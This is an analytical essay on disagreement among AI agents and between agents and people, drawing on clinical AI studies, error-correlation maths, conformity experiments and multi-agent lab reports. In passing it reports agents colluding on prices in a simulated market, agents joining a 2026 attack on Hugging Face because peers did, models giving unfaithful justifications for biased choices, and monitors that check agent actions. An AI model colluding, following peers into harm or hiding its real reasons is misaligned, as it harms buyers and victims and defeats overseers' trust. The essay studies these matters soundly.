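# Disagreement among AI agents, and between AI agents and people

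## What counts as disagreement, between whom and about what

A person and an AI system, or two AI systems, disagree when they make incompatible judgments about the same matter or pursue actions that cannot both be carried out. For example, an emergency doctor may be about to send a patient home when a diagnostic system using the same record flags the patient for admission. Only one of the two recommendations can be followed.

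*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) used emergency records from hospitals in Nashville and Boston to predict which patients would return within 30 days of discharge. A doctor who accepts the system's warning admits the patient instead of discharging them. The doctors' original decisions come from the records, but their reactions to the warnings were simulated. In the simulation, doctors accept every warning about patients who are elderly, take many medicines, have five or more chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint, and one warning in five about everybody else. The study therefore doesn't show how real doctors respond when a warning conflicts with their decision to discharge a patient.

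If the doctor sends the patient home anyway, that is an override, a person's decision to act against a machine's recommendation. If she admits the patient only because the system flagged him, that is deference, which means giving up one's own judgment for another agent's, whether or not that agent is right. If she calls a senior colleague who has the authority to decide, that is escalation to a person, and the colleague acts as arbiter. The arbiter could also be another AI system or a fixed rule such as "admit if either of them recommends it".

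*Dimensions of Disagreement*, a preprint by four cognitive and computer scientists at Princeton University (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), opens its abstract with the claim that as artificial agents spread, the need to manage disagreements grows correspondingly, both between people and machines and among the machines. The preprint offers no count in support, and the claim mostly serves to introduce a theoretical paper about the nature of disagreement. The abstract of the journal version, published under the same title in *Decision* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), omits the claim and starts from how psychologists have studied disagreement between people. The claim may still be right, but anyone who wants to test it has to decide what counts as a disagreement, and the count depends heavily on the definitions.

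### Who disagrees with whom

AI researchers define "agent" in several ways, some broader than others. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) quotes the classical definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat meets this definition. The paper also quotes Franklin and Graesser, who add that an autonomous agent acts over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Companies that buy such systems tend to care about a narrower category. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reserves the word "agentic" for systems that plan and carry out a sequence of actions on their own and thereby change the state of other systems.

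The hospital's prediction system fails that last test, since it outputs a risk estimate and changes nothing, but it can still contradict a doctor. For the study of disagreement, it makes sense to use an intermediate definition, in which an agent is a person, or an AI system that forms judgments or takes actions towards a goal with some independence. Counting people as agents is standard in research on multi-agent systems. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the community around the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, treat a human as another agent with particular abilities and constraints.

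The doctor and the diagnostic system are an example of human-machine disagreement. Machine-machine disagreement occurs when, for example, an AI agent submits a pull request (a proposed change to shared software that others must accept before it takes effect) and an AI reviewer rejects it as unsafe.

Disagreement between people is the baseline for comparison. According to the review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, when two equally experienced physicians disagree, they are trained to explain their reasoning to each other, which may help them find each other's errors. Philosophers call this peer disagreement, which *The Deception of Certainty*, following Grote and Berens, describes as two equally competent parties disagreeing over a proposition in their field. This routine breaks down with an algorithm because nobody knows how much weight to give its suggestion.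 The review also reports the argument that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning. Language models now produce a fluent rationale on request, but the problem remains because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, such explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer.

The claim that disagreement is growing depends on the baseline. If a hospital replaces a second human reader with an AI system, it gains human-machine disagreements but loses human-human ones, so the added burden is only the difference between the two.

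*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about the risks of AI, applies a strict test of incompatibility: two conclusions disagree only if they cannot both be held at once, so differences of emphasis do not count. Two conclusions may be incompatible because one negates the other, because they give opposite answers to the same underlying question, or because their presuppositions conflict.

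The measured rate of disagreement depends on how cases without a verdict are counted. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, compared doctors' readings of stress echocardiograms (ultrasound films of the heart under exertion) with the output of a commercial system, EchoGo Pro, for 854 patients. Doctor and system agreed on 512 and contradicted each other on 113. In 77 of those contradictions the doctor saw signs of disease and the system gave a low risk; in 36 it was the other way round. The system rejected another 222 scans for poor image quality, and in 7 further cases the doctor reached no verdict. The rate of disagreement is therefore 13% of all patients, or 18% of the 625 for whom both gave a verdict. The study's headline figure is 60% agreement, but most of the remaining 40% are scans the system rejected rather than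 disagreements.

Even the count of 113 may be too high under the strict test. The doctors looked for abnormal motion of the heart wall, while the system estimated the risk that an artery had narrowed by 70% or more. In principle, a milder narrowing could disturb the wall's motion, in which case both would be right.

### Divergence and representational misalignment

Oktar and colleagues' main contribution is to split disagreement into two dimensions. Divergence is the distance between two agents' judgments on the same question. If S is a statement and each agent assigns it a probability, then

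divergence = |P_A(S) − P_B(S)|.

If a doctor puts the chance of a return visit at 0.1 and a system puts it at 0.7, they differ by 0.6. Psychologists have usually meant this difference when they discuss disagreement, and asking each party one question is enough to estimate it.

Representational misalignment is a difference in how two agents internally organise the thing they are judging. (AI researchers also use "misalignment" for systems with bad goals, and an AI system can be misaligned in either sense without the other.) Oktar and colleagues illustrate it with Galileo and Pope Urban VIII. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models of the universe predicted much the same positions for the planets, so someone who asked both men only for the date of the next eclipse would have concluded that they agreed.

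Nobody can inspect a mind directly, so researchers usually ask each agent how similar pairs of items are, then correlate the agents' answers. This method works even if what looks red to one person looks green to another. If both find red closer to purple than to green, their representations have the same structure and they can talk about colour without trouble. For neural networks, researchers can instead compare the distances between the internal activations that different inputs produce.

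Here is a small constructed example. Two agents, A and B, rate how alike three patients are, from 0 to 1.

| Pair | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Patients 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Patients 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both agents' ratings average about 0.467. A's deviations from that average are 0.433, −0.267 and −0.167; B's are −0.167, −0.267 and 0.433. The products of the two agents' deviations in each row add up to −0.073. Dividing this by the sum of squared deviations, which is 0.287 for each agent, gives a correlation of about −0.26. A groups patients 1 and 2 together, perhaps by age, and B groups 2 and 3 together, perhaps by diagnosis. If both are then asked whether patient 1 should stay in hospital and each answers 0.8, the divergence between their answers is zero.

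Three pairs are far too few for a serious measurement, though. Correlating the ranks of the ratings instead of the ratings themselves gives +0.5 for the same table. Misalignment is a real and useful concept, but any single figure for it depends on which items the researcher chose, how many there were, and which formula was used.

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) contrasts clinicians, who rely on critical symptoms that are enough for a diagnosis, with an AI system that is often accurate but may use correlations with no clinical meaning. The two will give the same answer for most patients, but we can learn little from that agreement about a patient for whom the correlation fails.

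Conversely, two people can be aligned on what is measured and still disagree. In Oktar and colleagues' example, both believe that scientific research, rather than the pursuit of corporate profit, produces vaccines, so they are aligned on that measure. But one gives a probability of 0.8 to the statement that vaccines should be mandatory and the other gives 0.2, because only one of them trusts academic research, and trust was not measured.

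The theory is hard to prove wrong if every divergence between apparently aligned agents can be attributed to some component that nobody measured. The authors more or less concede this. They say that if one could measure everything relevant, alignment would imply convergence (given similar reasoning), and that if one measured only the final judgment, the two dimensions would become one. "Aligned" therefore always means aligned on something in particular. Alignment is also much harder to establish than convergence, because it takes a range of judgments to reveal a pattern, and a log of overrides usually records only divergence.

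*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) sorted cases by whether several AI agents reached the same conclusion and whether their written reasoning was similar. The agents reached the same conclusion in 142 cases, and in 118 of these their reasoning differed. Human annotators disagreed least on those 118, with a mean disagreement of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.64 where the agents' conclusions and reasoning both matched, and about 0.75 or higher where their conclusions differed. On this evidence, agreement reached through different reasoning looks more like corroboration than hidden disagreement, which counts against treating every such agreement as suspect. I would not rely on it heavily, because only 24 cases had matching conclusions and matching reasoning, and written reasoning is an indirect guide to the agents' representations.

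The distinction matters when one tries to settle a disagreement. The natural remedy is to give both sides the same evidence, but Oktar and colleagues argue that this can increase disagreement even when both sides update soundly. Two psychologists, Ross and Anderson, had written in 1982 that no sound way of updating could have this result. Suppose A and B both start at 0.5 on some claim. A thinks a certain source asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, while B thinks the source is dishonest and reverses those probabilities. When the source asserts the claim, A moves to 0.8 and B to 0.2 by Bayes' rule. After a second, independent assertion, they are at about 0.94 and 0.06. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 0.6 to 0.88, although both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

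The calculation assumes that both hold their view of the source fixed, but in practice people learn about a source while they learn from it. Oktar and colleagues suggest that this may help to explain algorithm aversion, people's loss of confidence in an algorithm after they see it err. Shared data can also leave everyone's views unchanged. The stars look the same size all year round, which earth-centred astronomers expected because they thought the earth stays put, and sun-centred astronomers expected because they thought the stars are very far away. The cycle of Venus did distinguish between the theories. The practical lesson is to look for evidence on which the two representations make different predictions. For A and B, that means evidence about the source's honesty, because another statement from the source will only make their disagreement worse.

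Oktar and colleagues draw a warning for AI from this. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards those the raters prefer. This reduces divergence from the raters, but it does not necessarily change how the model represents the subject, and it may remove the signs that would reveal a remaining difference. As evidence, they cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models pairs of ambiguous crime stories that differed only in which suspect had which race and gender. The models consistently picked the stereotyped suspect, then justified the choice with irrelevant details of the story, although developers had trained models of this kind to denounce racism.

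In the preprint, Oktar and colleagues feared that models could become undetectably misaligned. But Turpin's group did detect the bias, by systematically varying the cases until it showed up as a difference in judgment. The experiment therefore supports the journal version's weaker warning of a diminished capacity for detection. The models tested are also three years old.

### Facts, plans, interests and values

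Neither dimension covers subject matter, which largely determines what to do next. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* argues that one must distinguish types of disagreement before choosing how to handle them. Mirsky and colleagues offer a scheme for this, drawing on older work about the purposes of dialogue. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation.

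All of these disagreements can arise in an emergency department in one evening. Whether the patient will be back within 30 days is a question of fact, and the doctor can look for evidence by ordering another test, reading the older notes, or checking how often the system has been right about similar patients.

Suppose inquiry succeeds, and the doctor and the system now agree that the chance of a return is 40%. They may still recommend different plans. The doctor, for example, might propose sending the patient home with a nurse's visit the next morning. The sensible way to address this disagreement is to compare the plans against an aim that both sides share. Much apparent disagreement with prediction systems is probably about plans too. The model in Brown and colleagues' study predicted return visits, and the researchers translated a predicted return into a recommendation to admit. A doctor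 could accept all of the model's predictions and still discharge the patients.

Interests conflict if only one bed is left and another patient also needs it. More facts about the first patient will not remove the competition, so the parties have to bargain or somebody has to allocate the bed. Mirsky and colleagues' own example is a personal AI assistant that arranges its user's week. It must negotiate with other people, who have their own preferences, while deciding how much of its user's private information to disclose.

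Finally, the patient may rank a night at home above a small reduction in risk, while his daughter ranks them the other way. Mirsky and colleagues stress that neither is mistaken, and that combining these positions into a single recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. They want systems to keep legitimate differences of value visible and not to force a consensus. That seems right, but it doesn't provide a way to decide whether the patient leaves or stays tonight. Their scheme names a kind of conversation for disagreements about facts, plans and interests, but not for disagreements about values.

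The labels are still useful in practice, because mistaking one kind of disagreement for another can lead to a response that wastes effort or does harm. A hospital that treats a disagreement about values as one about facts will order tests that cannot settle it. Mirsky and colleagues similarly criticise common designs in which AI agents debate for a fixed number of rounds and then vote, or a language model acts as judge. These procedures return an answer whatever the question, and need not show which evidence supports it. Mirsky and colleagues favour argumentation methods, which state claims and objections explicitly so that users can challenge them.

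### Error, failed coordination and conflict of goals

Three neighbouring things look like disagreement in a log file, and a count that includes them all will run too high.

Disagreement is a conflict between two judgments, while error is a mismatch between a judgment and the truth, so two agents can agree and both be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts test questions by whether the human and the AI both answered correctly, only one did, or neither did. The last group can include questions on which they agreed on a wrong answer. When several agents tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and a second opinion from one of them is worth less than it appears.

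People who label data may also contradict one another because of a slip or because of a lasting difference in how they read. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces differences in labels to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic variation. A mistyped label is random and disappears on a second look, but an annotator who reads a sentence differently because of who he is will keep doing so. The opposite extreme from a slip is what Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, call a "faultless conflict" between a physician's diagnosis and a system's.

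One case in between is hard to classify. Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about AI tools in general. The cardiologists blamed discordance mainly on the tools' inability to take in a patient's history. If a system gives the best possible reading of a scan but the history shows that reading to be wrong, the system has handled its input correctly and still given a wrong answer about the patient. It is reasonable to count this as a disagreement, since the two verdicts conflict and somebody has to find out why. But it should be classified as one that a shared record would have prevented.

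In failed coordination, agents' actions conflict without the agents holding opposing judgments. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, describe how this happens when AI agents work in parallel. For example, two coding agents read the same file. One adds a safety check and saves the file. The other, still working from its old copy, then saves a different improvement and overwrites the check. Either agent might have kept both changes if it had seen them. Database engineers call this a lost update. Mraz and colleagues report that such anomalies occur even in simple coding tasks, because the software that assigns work to the agents does not track what each one reads and writes.

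The case is harder to classify if the second agent deletes the check on purpose because it looked redundant in an outdated copy of the file. That is a contrary judgment, but about a version that is no longer current. A fair test is to show both agents the current file and ask whether the check should stay. If the second agent would still delete it, they disagree. If not, the agents need a better way to keep their copies current, and no arbiter is necessary.

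Two agents have a conflict of goals when their aims cannot both be met, whatever they believe about the facts. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the general case, in which agents with different goals compete for resources or interfere with each other's actions. Two assistants that both want the only meeting room at ten may agree about everything else. Their goals conflict even before they try to book it. Once both try, they also disagree about what should happen, which is why Mirsky and colleagues include interests in their scheme. Many disagreements involve no conflict of goals, such as the one between the doctor and the diagnostic system, which both serve the patient's health.

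A conflict of goals can be hard to distinguish from a factual disagreement when it takes the form of a factual claim. Suppose the hospital also runs an agent for managing beds, with instructions to keep as many free as possible, and this agent rates the patient as low risk. It appears to disagree with the diagnostic system about a fact. The low rating may be its honest estimate or a bargaining position; Mirsky and colleagues warn that participants in such exchanges can misrepresent their constraints to secure a better arrangement. One could test this by changing the agent's instructions, but not the patient's record, and checking whether the rating changes. If it does, more medical evidence will not settle the matter, and someone at the hospital has to decide how much priority to give to keeping beds free.

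## Does disagreement grow with the number of agents?

An argument for the claim by Oktar and colleagues that the need to manage disagreements grows as artificial agents spread requires four premises:

1. More AI agents work in the same settings as each other and as people.
2. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents.
3. Enough of these pairs interact, and differ enough, for the number of disagreements to rise.
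4. The means by which people handle disagreement among themselves do not carry over to AI agents unchanged.

A company that doubles its staff also has more disagreements, and it usually copes by adding managers. So the first three premises establish only that a familiar problem grows, and the claim that the problem is distinct depends on the fourth. The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because AI agents often resemble one another far more closely than people do.

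### How many agents share a setting

The clearest first-hand count of AI agents comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published data on its own operations in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

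OpenAI measures time instead. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. OpenAI's later update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that the median researcher used $2,400 of agent computation a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. These figures point to steep growth, but hours and dollars don't convert into numbers of agents, since a longer run or a more expensive model raises both without adding another agent that could disagree.

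The number of agents depends on what counts as one agent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* explains that when OpenAI counts researchers who run four or more sessions at once, it includes the sub-agents that agents start. A researcher who launches one agent that divides the work among five sub-agents could be counted as running one agent or six. Sub-agents matter to the study of disagreement if they can reach different conclusions, but much less if they only fetch files.

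Public counts from outside the laboratories are weaker. Duprey (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents*, reported Microsoft's figure in November, but it is hard to interpret without a definition of an agent and a rule for whether idle ones count. The *Salesforce Agentic Enterprise Index 2026* reports that the number of active agents per organisation nearly tripled in a year, but Salesforce sells these agents and the index covers only its own platform. Vendors can also miss agents. Shivam, in *AI agents go mainstream, but most firms lack proper oversight*, reports that Microsoft's Cyber Pulse survey found that 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with no-code or low-code tools, and that 29% of employees admitted to using agents their employer had not approved. In February 2026, after analysing millions of interactions between people and agents,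 Anthropic still wrote in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that "we know surprisingly little" about how people use agents in the real world.

The premise also requires agents to share settings, which a count of agents can't establish. The best public evidence comes from GitHub, where most of the world's software is built. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that GitHub processed about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 2.6 million commits a week, or 4.5% of the public ones. These figures imply only about 58 million public commits a week, so most of the 275 million must be private, unless the figures come from different dates. And a commit to a project that nobody else touches can't contradict anyone. Anthropic's *Patterns and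 problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy, although the company expects contact between agents to increase soon. The number of agents is clearly growing, but how many of them encounter each other is much less clear.

### Counting pairs

A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the group has h people and a AI agents, h × a of those pairs consist of one person and one agent. If ten people go from working with ten AI agents to working with a hundred, the counts change as follows.

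| Group | Human pairs | Mixed pairs | Machine pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 10 AI agents | 45 | 100 | 45 | 190 |
| 10 people, 100 AI agents | 45 | 1,000 | 4,950 | 5,995 |

The number of agents has grown tenfold, and so has the number of pairs of one agent and one person, but the number of pairs of two agents has grown 110-fold. By the same formula, Anthropic's 30,000 agents form about 450 million pairs.

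The agents on that platform do not actually have 450 million working relationships. A hundred agents that all report to one coordinator have 100 links, not 4,950. If a company arranges them in ten teams of ten, each team has 45 internal pairs, and one representative from each team can deal with the other nine, which adds 45 more, for a total of 495. If every agent deals with six others however large the group becomes, the number of working pairs grows only in proportion to the number of agents, so a hundred agents have 300 pairs and a thousand have 3,000. Human organisations adopted hierarchies and departments partly to limit the number of working relationships.

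But a reporting line only limits who talks to whom, and agents that never talk can still conflict. Sharing a file was enough for the two coding agents in the last section to overwrite each other's changes. If a hundred agents report to one coordinator but edit the same codebase, any two of them may conflict, so the number of pairs that can conflict is back to 4,950. That number falls again only if someone also divides the files among the agents.

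Anthropic ran an experiment that shows both effects. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy browser game, with a shared forum and code repository. The number of possible pairs of agents rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80. As the groups grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests into the game, and the drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

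Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by hardly working together, with the typical agent writing nearly everything in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared code. The number of possible pairs of agents was the same for every model, so the differences came from how the agents divided the work. An abandoned pull request may reflect failed coordination rather than a contrary judgment, so the experiment shows that friction can grow with group size, but not that disagreement in the strict sense does.

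### How often two agents differ

Suppose two judges answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and each is right with probability q. Let r be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if knowing that one judge erred is no help in predicting whether the other did, and 1 if they always err together. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = (1 − q)² + r·q(1 − q).

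The judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Each is wrong with probability 1 − q, so one subtracts the shared errors from each judge's errors and adds the two remainders, which gives

P(disagree) = 2q(1 − q)(1 − r).

With q = 0.9 and r = 0, the judges disagree on 18% of cases and are both wrong on 1%. If r rises to 0.6, they disagree on only 7.2% but are both wrong on 6.4%. A hospital that tracked only disagreements would conclude that things had improved, even though each judge is as accurate as before and shared errors, which a second opinion cannot catch, are more than six times as common.

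Disagreement also depends on accuracy. If both judges are right 99% of the time and r is 0, they disagree on about 2% of cases. Better agents won't necessarily disagree less in practice, because people give them harder work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Two independent attempts at such a task would have had different outcomes about 35% of the time in March and 50% in October. The expression q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5, so agents will disagree more as their success rate rises from a low level to near 50%.

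To combine these rates with the pair counts, suppose everyone in the table judges the same patient with q = 0.9, the AI agents' errors correlate at 0.6 with each other, and people's errors are independent of everybody else's. These correlations are invented for the example. Ten people and ten agents would then produce about 29 disagreeing pairs on average, and ten people and a hundred agents would produce about 545. The rate per pair falls from 15% to 9%, because pairs of agents disagree less often and make up a larger share of all pairs, but the number of disagreeing pairs still rises almost nineteenfold. To keep the number of disagreeing agent pairs constant as the agents go from ten to a hundred, the correlation between their errors would have to rise from 0.6 to more than 0.99.

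This result counts pairs of agents that disagree, when it should count contested cases, because those take up managers' time. If ten out of a hundred agents dissent about one patient, 900 pairs disagree, but the hospital has one decision to make. With independent judges who are each right 90% of the time, two judges contest 18% of cases, ten contest 65%, and a hundred contest nearly all of them. Beyond that, adding agents to the same questions adds almost no contested cases. Adding agents to new questions does add contested cases, but only in proportion to the number of questions. The number of disputes grows like the number of pairs only if different pairs have different things to disagree about, as when each pair of agents working on a codebase shares a different file.

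### How similar AI agents are

The value of r therefore determines both how many disagreements occur and how many shared mistakes go unnoticed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance a third of the time. The paper also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, so it is not a value of r. It matters for questions with more than two possible answers, where two mistaken agents can disagree with each other and the formula above therefore underestimates disagreement.

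Oktar and colleagues cite two results that suggest where the similarity comes from. In a 2023 study by Moschella and colleagues, neural networks trained on the same data made similar predictions and organised their inputs in similar ways, despite random differences in how their training started. In the same year, Marti and colleagues estimated that 10 to 30 versions of each common concept, such as that of a familiar animal, exist among people. People mostly assume that others share their version. Oktar and colleagues infer that people's concepts may differ more because of their experience than because of their brains. If that is right, AI agents will become less alike as they accumulate different experience at work. Agents on a team that pursue different subgoals will see different data, so they may come to represent their common task differently.

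Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 show how alike agents can be when they share a model and a situation. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of the possible pairs of agents (153 of 435) therefore chose the same name, though they could have used almost any name. In a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program. All of the agents were Claude models. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different developers, but it still expects them to behave more alike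 than people would in the same situation.

Similar agents can still come into conflict. If 18 agents try to create a branch with the same name in one shared repository, they collide because they agree on the name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all started submitting requests automatically, up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A more varied group would probably have included some agents that waited. High correlation between agents reduces disagreement about facts but can increase competition for scarce resources.

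Easy agreement between agents can also be harmful. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market where each set its own price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A log would have contained no disputes between sellers, but buyers would have paid higher prices.

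On the other side, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) showed in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that models with almost equal accuracy can give conflicting predictions about whether the same offenders will reoffend. They call this predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 patients could be wrong about the same 100 and never disagree, or be wrong about entirely different patients and disagree on 200. A hospital that replaces one such model with the other could therefore get different predictions for up to a fifth of its patients.

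Even copies of one model can produce different results if people set them to work differently. Anthropic asked agents running Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. Agents working independently in parts of the code that the researchers had assigned found 21 flaws. A group of 45 agents that could talk to each other and choose where to look found 266, using about four times as much computation. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The lists don't contradict each other, and much of the difference between them comes from where the agents searched, since about half of the group's finds were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents.

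### Conformity and group size

So far, each agent has formed its judgment alone. Once agents can see each other's answers, r is no longer fixed, and the size of the group may influence it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on a study in *Science Advances* that tested whether it does. The study's preprint is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

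The researchers gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again, and this went on until each agent had had about ten turns. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree or to follow the majority. If N₊ agents hold the first option and N₋ the second, the state of a group of N is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N, which runs from −1 to 1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

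P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 60 agents in 100 hold the first option, so that m = 0.2. With β = 0, an agent picks either option with equal probability. With β = 1, it picks the first option about 60% of the time, so the split stays about the same. With β = 3, it does so 77% of the time, so the majority grows. A group of N agents reaches unanimity within a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

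Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β weakened as the group grew. Agreement became extremely unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. The estimated limit for GPT-4 Turbo was around 1,000 agents, and the researchers found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000.

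For some models, disagreement does grow with the number of agents. An evenly split group of 150 contains 5,625 disagreeing pairs. But the limit was higher for more capable models, and all of these models are now old. If the trend has continued, groups of current agents will settle arbitrary questions unanimously at almost any size a company is likely to use.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (August 2026) offers a different explanation of the limit. It repeated the measurements with six models and found that agents recognised a strong majority (three to one) perfectly in groups of every size. Only their response to a narrow majority got worse in larger groups. On this account, agents in a large group are as willing to conform as those in a small one, but can't tell from a long list which side is ahead. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and reported no major differences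 between models, or between long and short lists, in simple counting tasks. An easy way to test the two accounts would be to give the agents the totals as well as the list. If the newer account is right, the limit should largely disappear.

Öz stresses that the experiment had no correct answer and no consequences, and that all the agents had the same information. It is a good model of choosing a name for a branch, but not of diagnosing a patient, where an agent may have evidence against the majority. In Anthropic's hidden-information experiment, most groups voted with their shared facts and against decisive facts that single members held, which suggests that conformity persists when there is a right answer. Agents also agreed too much outside the laboratory, when OpenAI agents joined one another in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Lessons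 from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), one of them justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing it.

When a group includes people, the effect of adding agents may change direction. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), researchers varied the proportion of AI agents in mixed groups playing repeated description games, in which the players could develop shared conventions. A few agents helped the group converge because they adapted to the people's conventions. At intermediate proportions, neither side fully adapted to the other and convergence became unstable. When agents were a large majority, consensus returned, but on conventions that the agents had introduced. This pattern fits the number of pairs made up of one person and one agent. A group of 20 has 36 such pairs with two agents, 100 with ten, and 36 again with eighteen. If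 these mixed pairs find it hardest to agree, an organisation adopting agents would see the most disagreement midway through the transition, and a low rate of disagreement afterwards might mean only that people had given up their own conventions.

### Whether people's methods carry over

If the number of disagreements does rise, organisations have long experience with settling them, but Anthropic and others argue that this experience rests on assumptions that don't hold for AI agents. The main possible reasons are that agents act quickly, are easy to copy, lack a reputation, and have unclear authority over one another.

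Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that agents on Anthropic's own platform made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 370 a second, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. Checking the decisions by hand, at one a minute for eight hours a day, would take about 67,000 people. The monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Each block is arguably a disagreement between the agent and the monitor. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people for a final decision.

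Stock markets faced the problem of speed before many of the places where agents now work. De Marzo and colleagues note that interactions between trading bots can make prices collapse within minutes, and that such crashes have prompted trading curbs. A curb works because it stops everyone without anyone having to establish who is right. That is a reasonable model for a codebase, where a pause does little harm, but not for an emergency department.

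Copying is harder to find a precedent for. As Anthropic points out, an operator can duplicate or repurpose an agent at will. This undermines any procedure that relies on counting agents. Someone who wants to win a vote among agents can add fifty more, and even if nobody cheats, fifty copies provide far less independent evidence than fifty people. The average of n estimates whose errors correlate at r is about as reliable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For n = 50 and r = 0.6, that is about 1.6. Human organisations also face ballot-stuffing and groupthink, but they can normally assume that large numbers of witnesses are hard to produce and have led separate lives.

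Anderson recommends that the systems which monitor agents always run on different models from the agents, ideally from different families. That should lower r, but Kim and her co-authors found that accurate models err together even when they come from different companies, which suggests it will help less than hoped. Copying also has the advantage that a case is easy to rerun under changed instructions, as with the bed-managing agent in the last section. This is impossible with a human witness, who remembers the first hearing.

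Reputation is a weaker candidate, because large organisations also deal with strangers all the time. Anthropic observes that courts discount the testimony of interested parties and that people in markets can lose their good name if they manipulate others, whereas agents have no established reputation, no court to appeal to and no colleagues who remember them. But a hospital that takes on a temporary doctor relies on her licence, her references and somebody's liability for her mistakes, and the company that operates an agent can bear liability in the same way. A model's record could even be more informative than a doctor's, since thousands of copies contribute to it. The main limits on its value are how quickly developers replace versions and how much an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions.

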